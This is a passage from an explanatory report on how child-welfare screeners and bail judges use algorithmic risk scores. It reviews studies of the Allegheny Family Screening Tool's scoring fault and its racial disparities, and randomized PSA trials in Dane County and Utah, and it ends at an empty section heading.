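For the reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a referral changes the odds that staff screen it in. Their model includes the assessed score, whether the referral qualified for the flag, whether it came before or after the launch, and four kinds of display error. The effects of the score and the flag can differ before and after the launch. The model also adjusts for the month, the type of allegation and the screener who handled the call, because some screeners investigate more readily than others.

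The model's estimates therefore compare families whose correct scores were the same, whereas the 2020 comparison of the 11-to-15 band used families whose displayed scores were similar.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each coefficient in the model is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied:

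*e*^0.530 ≈ 1.70

If staff would screen in half of a group of referrals, the odds of screening in are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.7 gives 1.7 to 1, or a screen-in rate of 63%.

The table converts the researchers' coefficients in this way. The last column comes from a second regression, which covers only the referrals that staff screened in. It estimates the odds that the agency then accepted the family for services or reopened a closed case.

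| Display error | Coefficient for screening in | Odds of screening in multiplied by | Margin of error | Odds of later agency action multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 0.530 | 1.70 | 1.52 to 1.90 | 2.76 |
| Score too high | 0.174 | 1.19 | 1.07 to 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 0.721 | 2.06 | 0.98 to 4.32 | 0.24 |
| Flag missing by mistake | −0.220 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.93 | 1.13 |

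Staff investigated families whose displayed scores were too low more often than other families with the same assessed score, and the agency was also more likely to act afterward. If staff had relied on the display alone, they would have investigated these families less often than the others. The researchers conclude that staff avoided errors of omission by drawing on other information.

The researchers reach the same conclusion about missing flags. Because 86% of the qualifying referrals without a flag also had a score that was too low, they add the two coefficients. The sum, 0.310, means the odds of an investigation were about 1.36 times those for similar referrals with a correct display.

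The −0.220 is still meaningful on its own. It means that, among qualifying families with too-low scores, those without the flag had about 20% lower odds of investigation than those with it. From a screen-in rate of 77%, that would be a drop of about four percentage points. The effect is small, but it suggests that staff closed some referrals they would have investigated if the flag had appeared.

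The evidence on mistaken flags points towards automation bias. A mistaken flag usually came with a score that was too high, so the two coefficients should again be added together. Their sum is 0.895, which multiplies the odds of screening in by about 2.45 and would raise a screen-in rate of 50% to 71%. If these errors had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time, so the result missed the researchers' 1% significance threshold. When staff investigated these families, the agency was much less likely to act.

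Automation bias would produce this pattern of more investigations that find less. But the estimate of how often staff investigated depends on 41 referrals, and the estimate of what they found depends on only the ones they screened in. De-Arteaga and colleagues seem right to call the result a hint.

Scores that were too high had a smaller effect. The agency was no less likely to act after those investigations, so the extra ones may have been justified. The effect was largest among families with low assessed scores, where the researchers acknowledge that some automation bias may have occurred.

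The main estimates barely changed when the researchers used other kinds of regression or looked only at the months near the launch. The main model fits imperfectly because it gives each extra point on the score the same effect on the log-odds, whereas before the launch an extra point mattered mostly among low-scoring families. A more flexible model led to the same conclusions.

### Why a low score could still have misled staff

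De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from a family's other records, so the errors were not random. This makes sense if the software was replacing real entries with zeros, because a family with no history has no entries to replace. Families whose displayed scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same assessed score, and the agency's later actions suggest that they were.

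Staff had more reason to investigate these families, but the score they saw gave them less reason to. The estimate of 1.70 thus combines both effects, and the regression can't separate them.

Suppose staff would investigate 50% of an ordinary group of families with a given assessed score. A second group has the same assessed score but is in more danger, and staff would investigate 75% of it if they saw the correct number. Because of the fault, they see a lower number and investigate only 63%. The second group's odds of investigation are still about 1.7 times the first group's, as in the reanalysis, even though the wrong score has prevented 12 investigations per 100 referrals.

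The agency's later actions don't rule this out. If low scores made staff hesitate, staff would have investigated only especially worrying calls. The agency would then have accepted a large share of those families for services, as it did. A missed danger could show up only among families whose referrals staff closed, and the second regression leaves those families out.

The findings are strong evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly, because doing so would have produced the opposite pattern. They are much weaker evidence that low scores had no influence. The researchers' claim that staff "avoided errors of omission" is too broad if it means that the fault never caused staff to miss anyone.

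### The assessed score isn't the truth

A corrective override brings the decision closer to the assessed score, but it could sometimes be worse for the child. Even with correct inputs, the model estimates long-term risk, while a screener has to decide whether this call needs an investigation now.

The assessed score may also include some hindsight, because the county's information about the adults in a case could change after the call. If an investigator learns that someone other than the mother hurt the child, and that person has a long record, the assessed score might be higher than the original. Staff would then appear to have ignored a score that was too low, even though it was correct given what anyone knew at the time. Investigations are likely to uncover such facts, so this could make staff look better at detecting errors than they were. The problem matters less if, as the researchers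 believe, changes in people's recorded roles rarely altered scores much.

### What staff had besides the score

The fault affected the model's inputs but not the county's own records, so screeners could still look up the jail bookings or earlier investigations that the software had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the good results. Screeners also had the caller's account and could form a view before they ran the AFST.

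Screeners could override a wrong score without knowing it was wrong. A screener might have thought a score of 12 was accurate and still investigated because the caller described a serious injury or the family had a long history. Screeners who distrusted every score would also have overridden many wrong scores without spotting any errors.

This limits how far the findings apply to other mistakes. If the county's records had been wrong, the model would have used the same false information the screeners saw. Screeners would also find it harder to correct a model that gave too much weight to an accurate fact, because nothing in the records would contradict the score.

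Many of the screeners had learned the job before the AFST existed and were used to reading the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they can't answer this because their data end in December 2017.

The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the inputs, a screener might have noticed a zero next to the name of someone with a known record. But the researchers point out that staff might also trust a neat list of inputs and stop checking the original records. Judges who use the PSA see every factor, so they could catch this kind of error, but they may also be less inclined to look any further.

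### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Courts have made similar mistakes with sentencing guidelines. In Maryland's circuit courts, staff use a worksheet to calculate a recommended sentence, which the judge is free to ignore. The recommendation is not a risk score, but an arithmetic error can make it too lenient or too severe, just as the AFST fault made scores too low or too high.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, looked for cases in which the recommended sentence did not match the facts. They judged that these mismatches came from human error and were unrelated to what the judge wanted. If so, cases with errors are otherwise much like cases without them, and a difference in sentences shows the influence of the recommendation. The scoring fault in Allegheny County doesn't allow as clean a comparison, because it was more likely to affect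 some families than others.

The mistaken recommendations influenced judges in drug and violent cases, even though the guidelines were only advisory. For violent offences, judges readily followed recommendations that were too lenient but tended to discount those that were too severe. They did not make this distinction for drug and property offences, which are simpler and more common.

Allegheny's screeners, unlike the judges, seem to have leaned towards investigating. They often investigated even when the displayed score was too low, and the only hint of automation bias among flagged calls involved families the software had wrongly marked as high risk. Perhaps people accept an error more easily when it favours the choice they already find safer or more appealing. A screener may fear closing a call about a child who is later hurt, while a judge may welcome official support for a shorter sentence.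 Albright's account of blame in Kentucky would fit the judges' behaviour. But neither study measured these motives, and the Allegheny side of the comparison depends heavily on the 41 wrong flags.

Experience reduced errors in Maryland, where Bushway and colleagues found fewer mistakes for common offences and among court professionals who had completed more worksheets. Errors in the AFST came from a database lookup, so experience at the hotline could help staff override a wrong score but not make the score more accurate.

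In Maryland, parole boards also counteracted the remaining influence of the guidelines, so the net effect on time served appears to have been small. In Allegheny County, an investigator can close a case that a wrong flag helped to open, but by then the family has already been investigated. If staff close a referral because of a wrong score, the county may not reconsider it unless someone calls the hotline again.

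## Why studies of racial gaps in Allegheny County disagree

About 13% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but half of the referrals that hotline staff can choose to investigate involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). Critics feared that the AFST would repeat past bias because its developers had trained it on records of past decisions. Three research teams have since studied its effect on the racial gap in screening, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that workers' decisions had a smaller gap than the tool alone would have produced, another that the tool left the gap unchanged, and the third that the tool reduced the gap in workers' decisions. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared the decisions with different baselines.

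### Staff compared with an automatic rule

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions with those the AFST alone would have produced on the same discretionary referrals. Their data ran from August 2016 to mid-2018. The simulated rule screened in only children with a score of 15 to 20. It would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points.

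The researchers also watched and interviewed staff at work. They concluded that staff narrowed the gap by considering everything they knew about a referral and by allowing for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes one worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old prison records raise scores more often for Black families, ignoring them would narrow the gap even if the worker never thought about race. The interviews can't show how much of the narrowing this kind of reasoning explains.

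In April 2022, county employees told the researchers that some of the ID numbers for children in the data were wrong, and recommended different rules for excluding referrals. The researchers reran all their analyses with new data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports the results. The number of children counted as referred after the launch fell from 51,750 to 35,697. In the new data, the automatic rule would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, while staff screened in 50.2% and 43.1%. The main finding was unchanged, since the racial gap was still smaller under staff decisions (7.1 points) than it would have been under the automatic rule (17.9 points).

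The finding that the automatic rule was more accurate than staff did not hold in the new data. Judged by the outcomes the AFST predicts, the rule was right for 51.0% of children in the original data and staff for 46.5%. In the new data, staff were slightly ahead, at 50.4% compared with 48.4%. The researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate overall.

### Is a fully automatic AFST a fair comparison?

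Allegheny County never proposed to let the AFST decide by itself, and Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison as purely theoretical. Cheng and colleagues made it because some critics worry that an agency short of money might one day use such a tool to replace staff. Their simulation estimates how that would affect Black and white families.

The result depends on a rule the researchers had to choose. They set the cut-off at 15 because they believed staff treated scores of 15 or more as advice to investigate. The county's only default in those years was the mandatory screen-in flag, for placement scores of 18 or more. The researchers' rule would also have led to many more investigations, covering 58% of children in the new data, whereas staff screened in about 47% of the Black and white children.

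Other cut-offs give different gaps. According to figures reported by Stapleton and colleagues, screening in only the flagged children would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. Screening in everyone with a score of 10 or more would have covered 89.7% and 75.8%, a gap of 13.9 points. Both gaps are larger than the 7.1 points for staff, but the claim that staff removed 11 points of disparity applies only to the cut-off of 15.

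De-Arteaga and colleagues made the comparison fairer in their 2022 reanalysis by having the tool screen in the same share of referrals as staff did, starting with the highest scores. The tool alone would have screened in 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of others, a gap of 15 points, compared with nine points for staff using the tool. Matching the overall rate shrinks the difference between the tool and staff to about six points, although the two studies also used different data.

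Neither comparison shows that staff were trying to correct the tool. In the new data, staff screened in 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the AFST was introduced, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. Afterward the gap was 7.1 points. Staff could have produced almost the same gap by deciding much as they had before.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the finding. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, say it showed that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions. But a gap in screen-in rates doesn't show which decisions were errors, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect real differences in need.

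### Staff before and after the tool

Measuring the effect of adopting the AFST requires a comparison with staff who didn't have it. In their reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before the launch, staff screened in 68% of referrals involving a Black child and 59% of other referrals. Afterward, they screened in 62% and 53%, respectively. Both rates fell by six points, so the gap stayed at nine points.

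At every score, staff were more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children than other referrals. The researchers estimated that before the tool's launch, the odds of being screened in were about 1.5 times as high for referrals involving Black children, after adjusting for the score, the type of allegation and the screener. That difference hardly changed after the launch. A higher score also increased screen-ins by about the same amount for both groups, whereas in Kentucky, judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

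The results for poverty are less clear. Screen-in rates fell from 66% to 58% for children from neighbourhoods where at least 20% of households were below the poverty line, and from 61% to 57% for children from other neighbourhoods. The gap therefore shrank from five points to one. The tool alone would have screened in 65% of the children from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of the others. In the adjusted analysis, however, the researchers found no significant effect of the tool's launch on the gap in actual screen-in rates, and they don't credit the tool with narrowing it.

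Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, January 2010 to September 2019, and reached a different conclusion about race. Their data covered 79,725 discretionary referrals. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the AFST under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company.

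Like Albright in Kentucky, they used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in screening for Black referrals with the change for white ones. They counted a referral as Black if at least one child on it was Black, and as white if it included a white child and no Black children.

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in Black referrals than white ones. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, or about 31%. Among referrals with similar allegations, callers and children, and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points afterward. The researchers used the latest version of the model to score older referrals.

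This finding and the reanalysis are closer than they sound. A rough calculation from the number of referrals gives the unchanged nine-point gap a margin of error of about 2.5 points in either direction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could have missed a small narrowing. The range for the 3.3 points is about 1.9 to 4.7. The two samples must also have differed in other ways, because staff screened in about 60% of referrals in one and 44% in the other. Such differences can change results substantially. In Cheng and colleagues' original data, the overall screen-in rate rose by about ten points after the launch, but in the corrected data it didn't noticeably change.

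The timing of the change weakens Rittenhouse and colleagues' case. They report that the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and later rebounded, but the AFST was in use for only the last five months of that year. The gap was also unusually small from April to June, before the launch. Some of the 2016 drop may therefore be unrelated to the AFST.

When the county introduced the tool, it also narrowed its field-screen rule and gave screeners a larger role, although the researchers write that, as far as they know, it made no other change to screening. The new rule mattered most for families with children aged four to six, and Black referrals tend to include more young children. The researchers adjusted for children's ages, but that doesn't fully separate the rule's effect from the tool's if the rule changed how staff treated a particular age group.

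### Case openings and removals

Investigators don't see the AFST score. If the tool changed what happened after an investigation, it probably did so by changing which families were investigated.

*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023), an earlier draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, is the only version that reports results for case openings. Before the tool, investigations of Black referrals were 5.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an open case than investigations of white ones, and that gap later narrowed by 5.2 points. When the researchers subtracted any change in the gap among mandatory investigations, they estimated that the tool closed 5.6 points of a 6.1-point gap.

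Most of this change came from white families. Compared with mandatory investigations, investigations of white referrals became 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an open case, while the change for Black referrals was not statistically significant. Staff may have been choosing to investigate white families with more serious problems than before.

The draft found the reverse for removals from home within three months. The removal rate fell by 1.9 points after investigations of Black referrals and did not clearly change for white ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues offer two explanations. Earlier investigations may have allowed Black families to get help at home before a removal became necessary, or the tool may have prompted staff to investigate Black families at low risk of removal whom they would not have investigated before.

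If the second explanation is right, Black families would be worse off even though the gap shrank. Suppose nine of every 100 investigations of Black families lead to a removal. If staff open 20 more investigations and none leads to a removal, the removal rate falls from 9% to 7.5%. The same number of children are removed, and 20 more families are investigated.

The published paper avoids this problem by counting removals among all discretionary referrals, whether or not staff screened them in. Before the county introduced the tool, the removal rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for Black referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that this gap narrowed by 1.9 points, or by 1.7 when they use mandatory referrals for comparison. The margin of error for the second estimate runs from roughly no change to a narrowing of 3.5 points.

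### Why the gap might have narrowed

Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the default to investigate the highest-risk families. Among referrals that scored 18 to 20, the screening gap was 9.2 points before the tool and narrowed by 6.0 points. This change lasted, unlike the overall one. A default leaves less room for individual judgement, so staff who had treated Black and white families differently would have fewer chances to do so.

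Racial gaps also varied less from screener to screener after the tool was introduced. The researchers calculated a gap for each of 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls in both periods, and several had large gaps before the tool.

The default can't have worked fully at first, because the software fault hid most of the flags, although high scores usually still appeared. The reanalysis only weakly supports the explanation. Among referrals that qualified for the flag, screen-ins rose less when a Black child was involved, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

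Staff could also have narrowed the gap by overlooking Black children in danger. To check, the researchers counted referrals that staff screened out but where the child was removed from home within six months. These cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of white referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% of Black referrals. The researchers take the declines as a sign that staff were catching serious cases they had previously missed, especially among white families.

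However, removals were becoming less common in general. From the paper's figures, the share of mandatory investigations followed by a removal within six months fell from 5.8% to 4.3% for white referrals and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black ones. That decline could explain the whole drop in missed cases. But missed cases dropped only among high-scoring referrals, where the default applied, which supports the researchers' explanation, since a general decline in removals should have reduced missed cases at lower scores too.

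Screen-ins that didn't lead to a removal became slightly less common for both races overall, but more common among high-scoring referrals. Whether the default helped those families depends on what they got from the investigation. The researchers argue that many of the families may have benefited from services at home, but they didn't measure whether they did.

The default may also limit how far the result applies elsewhere. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomized trial at another agency, reports a smaller racial gap mainly among low-risk children.

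### How both claims can be true

This table gives the gap in screen-in rates, in percentage points, for each of the three sets of decisions the studies measured. Stapleton and colleagues counted children, while the other two teams counted referrals.

| Study | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | The tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, new data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
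| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not simulated |

The claim that workers reduced the tool's gap compares the last two columns, and the first two studies support it. The claim that the tool reduced workers' gap is based on the first two columns. Rittenhouse and colleagues support that claim, the new data show a very small change in the same direction, and the reanalysis shows none. The two claims sound opposed because they use different baselines, but this doesn't explain why the before-and-after results differ across studies.

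It may seem odd that staff with the tool could have a smaller gap than either staff alone or the tool alone. If staff simply split the difference between their own judgement and the score, their gap would fall somewhere in the middle. But they can use the score for some decisions and ignore it for others. Suppose a hotline gets 100 Black referrals, 40 of them with high scores, and 100 white referrals, 20 of them with high scores:

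| Who decides | Black, high score | Black, lower score | White, high score | White, lower score | Total screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 28 of 40 | 21 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 49 Black, 36 white | 13 |
| Staff with the tool | 32 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 47 Black, 36 white | 11 |
| The tool alone | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 40 Black, 20 white | 20 |

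Before the tool is introduced, staff in this example are more likely to investigate Black families than other families with similar scores. With the tool, they screen in 80% of high-scoring referrals and 25% of the rest, regardless of race. The tool has reduced the racial gap in staff decisions, and that gap is still much smaller than the tool's own.

### Equal rates and equal risk

In the example, staff with the tool treat Black and white families with similar scores identically, but an 11-point gap remains because a larger share of Black referrals have high scores. To equalise the overall rates, staff would have to investigate white families more often than Black families with similar scores. If the scores measured danger accurately, this would mean leaving some Black children in danger that would have led to a visit for a white child, or investigating white families with less reason.

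But families with the same score may not be in the same danger. Referrals of Black families tend to include more children, which pushes up the displayed score because the AFST shows only the highest child's score. Saxena and Guha describe related criticism by Gerchick and colleagues, who argue that combining scores across a household makes families "risky by association" and object to the model's use of facts about a family's past that never change.

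Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for danger more directly by comparing Black and white children who had the same chance of entering foster care within six months if staff left them at home. Nobody can observe that chance for children whose families staff investigated, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the racial gap. Before the tool, staff were between 8.8 and 10.4 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black referral than a white one at the same level of danger. Afterward the range was 6.2 to 7.2 points, so most of the unexplained gap remained.

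This measure assumes that removal is an equally good sign of danger for both races. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research that found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same is true in Allegheny County, a Black child with the same chance of removal as a white child is, on average, in less danger. The true gap at equal danger would be larger than the researchers' estimate, both before and after the AFST was introduced. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken. If so, their estimate of how much the gap narrowed could still be right even if their estimate of its size is wrong.

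## Randomized trials that gave judges a risk score

A randomized trial avoids much of the guesswork in the court studies so far. Chance determines which cases come with a score, so defendants with and without one are similar on average. If judges treat the two groups differently, the score is probably the reason. Imai and colleagues believe their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first to test an algorithmic risk score this way in real criminal cases, although researchers had tested bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier.

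### The Dane County trial

Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got a printout only if the case number was even. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

The "judge" in these studies was a court commissioner, who decided between a signature bond and cash bail. According to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the prosecution and defence also received the PSA in even-numbered cases. The trial therefore measures the score's effect on the whole hearing, including any change in what the lawyers argued.

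PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in the county where the prosecution wanted $300 cash bail for a man who had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The official deciding the case called it "a close call" but followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year's cases, following each person for 12 months and counting only their first arrest in the study. This left 1,891 cases:

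| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Smaller cash bond, up to about $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Larger cash bond | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The two columns are nearly the same, and chance could easily explain the differences.

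The final results, which Griffin and colleagues reported in January 2024, show that the PSA changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less. People with low scores got cash bail less often when the PSA was available. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so an unchanged average doesn't mean that the judge ignored the score.

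These changes in bail had no detectable effect on new crime, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. With the PSA, 28% of people were involved in a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% without it.

Before these results were available, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). Early in the research, it had also rescheduled first hearings so that people saw a court official sooner, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. In the trial, unlike in a before-and-after study, that change should have affected cases with and without the PSA equally.

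### Defendants whose behaviour depends on bail

A risk score can improve or worsen a judge's decisions without making the judge harsher or more lenient overall. Suppose a judge sets cash bail for 25 of every 100 people with or without the score, but the score changes which 25. Decisions improve if bail moves from people who would have behaved well without it to people whom it would stop from committing a crime, and they get worse if bail moves the other way.

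Imai and colleagues therefore sorted defendants by how they would behave under each decision:

| Group | If released on a signature bond | If the judge sets cash bail | What a useful score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No misconduct | No misconduct | Make the judge more lenient |
| Preventable | Misconduct | No misconduct | Make the judge stricter |
| Risky | Misconduct | Misconduct | Depends on the cost of jail and other values |

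Each person gets only one decision, so nobody can observe which group that person belongs to. The trial can still show whether the PSA made the judge more lenient or stricter with "preventable" people on balance. If they are the only people whose behavior depends on bail, a rise in misconduct with the PSA would mean the judge had become more lenient with them.

Estimating the size of the effect in each group takes a stronger assumption, because the trial randomized who got a PSA but judges chose who got cash bail. The researchers had to assume that, among defendants with similar records, the judge's choice was unrelated to how they would behave. That assumption could fail if, for example, a lawyer told the judge that a defendant had a steady job, so the researchers also tried models in which unrecorded information like this linked the judge's choice to the defendant's behavior. The results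 were broadly similar. The researchers also assumed that bail never causes misconduct, though someone might commit a crime to raise the money.

For missed court dates, an estimated 67% of people were safe, 20% were risky, 6% would have needed only a small cash bond to keep them from missing court, and 7% would have needed a large one. The PSA had little effect on judges' decisions in any of these groups.

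The PSA may have affected men and women differently. Without it, 79% of women and 74% of men got a signature bond. With it, 84% of women and 72% of men did. These raw differences could be due to chance. In the researchers' model, the PSA significantly widened the gap between men and women among those at risk of violent crime, but the study included only 400 women, and few of them were arrested for violence. The PSA seemed to make the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk, but a tool meant to distinguish high-risk from low-risk people shouldn't have that effect.

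Griffin and colleagues think the final results showed no change in conduct partly because bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA led to cash bail for about 13 more of every 100. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, misconduct would fall by less than one case per 100 people, which would be very hard to detect.

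The effect could have been larger if the extra bail had gone mainly to the people who would respond to it. But the PSA is designed to predict misconduct after release, not how a person would respond to bail, and a person can be very likely to miss court whether or not the judge sets bail.

Their other explanation is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. This comparison includes anyone who spent at least a day out of jail. If people with high scores spent less time free, they had fewer chances to miss court, which would make the score look less predictive than it was. Griffin and colleagues call both explanations their best guesses.

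### The judge, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone

The trial can also help answer whether the judge should have followed the PSA more often. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and a hypothetical court in which the PSA's recommendation was final. They used an updated version of the first-year data and reduced each decision to a signature bond or cash bail:

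| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The increase was 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that puts it between about two and ten points. Even with the printout, the judge gave a signature bond to nearly half of the people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail.

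Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

In the earlier version of the data, 22.4% of the group without the PSA (211 of 943 people) were false negatives, meaning they got a signature bond and then committed a new crime. With the PSA, the share was 1.1 percentage points lower, at 21.3% (202 of 948).

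False positives are harder to measure, since nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment means that about the same share of each group would have committed no new crime on one. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people, fewer of them get unnecessary cash bail. Without the PSA, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. The share of false positives must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 points, though the share itself is unknown.

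Together, these figures suggest the PSA reduced errors by 1.7 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the true effect could be a useful reduction in errors or a harmful increase. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant difference for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates in a fuller analysis that adjusts for defendants' characteristics.

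Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder because the PSA was never used alone to make the final decision. In the group without the printout, following the PSA would have meant signature bonds for 89 people who got cash bail from the judge. Anywhere from none to all of them might have behaved well on signature bonds, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data.

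Even allowing for this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the judge for all three outcomes. For violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. The judge did not classify people clearly better or worse with the PSA than without it.

Much of the PSA's disadvantage comes from harsher recommendations. In the group without the printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge set it for 25%. Suppose six of every 100 people would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond, and both the judge and the PSA chose cash bail for all six. The PSA would still recommend unnecessary bail for 30 people, compared with 19 for the judge. A more lenient matrix could reduce the PSA's number without changing the scores.

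This helps explain the contrast with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Dane County comparison tests the recommendations as written, including how strict they are.

The choice between the judge and the PSA alone also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues preferred the judge if unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below those thresholds, they couldn't tell which was better. The PSA alone wasn't clearly better at any value they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

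They also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. The best rule was to show it only for people who had fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, plus a flag for violent crime, but this would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point. Llama 3, an older language model, also recommended too much cash bail when given the same inputs, though newer models might perform differently.

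### Paper files in Utah

The Dane County researchers couldn't see everything the lawyers told the judge. A later trial in four Utah counties largely avoided this problem because judges made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (*Triage Score*, 2026) had the same materials as the judges: the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal history the judge looked up online and, in some cases, the PSA.

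The researchers randomized by defendant, so a person arrested again stayed in the same group. They analysed 9,855 first arrests. The study left out some people with records from other states, because Utah's software couldn't always read those records.

Utah judges were generally harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient. The Utah judges released 924 people on their own recognizance in cases without the PSA (about 18%) and 1,137 in cases with it (about 24%). Because PSAs were assigned at random, this increase of about five percentage points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, is good evidence that the tool made judges more lenient.

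Most of the increase was among people whom the PSA recommended releasing. Judges released about 20% of this group without the PSA and 28% with it, as calculated from the paper's figures. Even with the PSA, they set cash bail for most of the rest. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge followed 89% of recommendations for a signature bond when given the PSA. Utah judges may have been more cautious because nobody argued for the defendant and a later hearing could change the decision, but their reasons can't be determined from the counts.

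Judges and the PSA each seem to have picked up something about risk. Without the PSA, new arrests within two years were distributed as follows:

| | PSA recommended release | PSA did not recommend release |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released the person | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

People given cash bail were rearrested more often, regardless of the PSA's recommendation. Judges may have noticed risks that the recommendation didn't reflect, but bail could also have increased rearrests, for example if someone lost a job because of a few days in jail. The table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Overall, the rearrest rate was roughly 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

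Imai and colleagues use the trial to argue for a "triage score", which would consider both what a person would do if the judge set bail and what they would do if released without it. The score would allow for a "backlash" group, for whom bail makes misconduct more likely. The Dane County analysis had assumed there was no such group. The paper develops a way to evaluate decisions using both possibilities but doesn't build a score that courts could use.

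### How a trial can change the way judges respond

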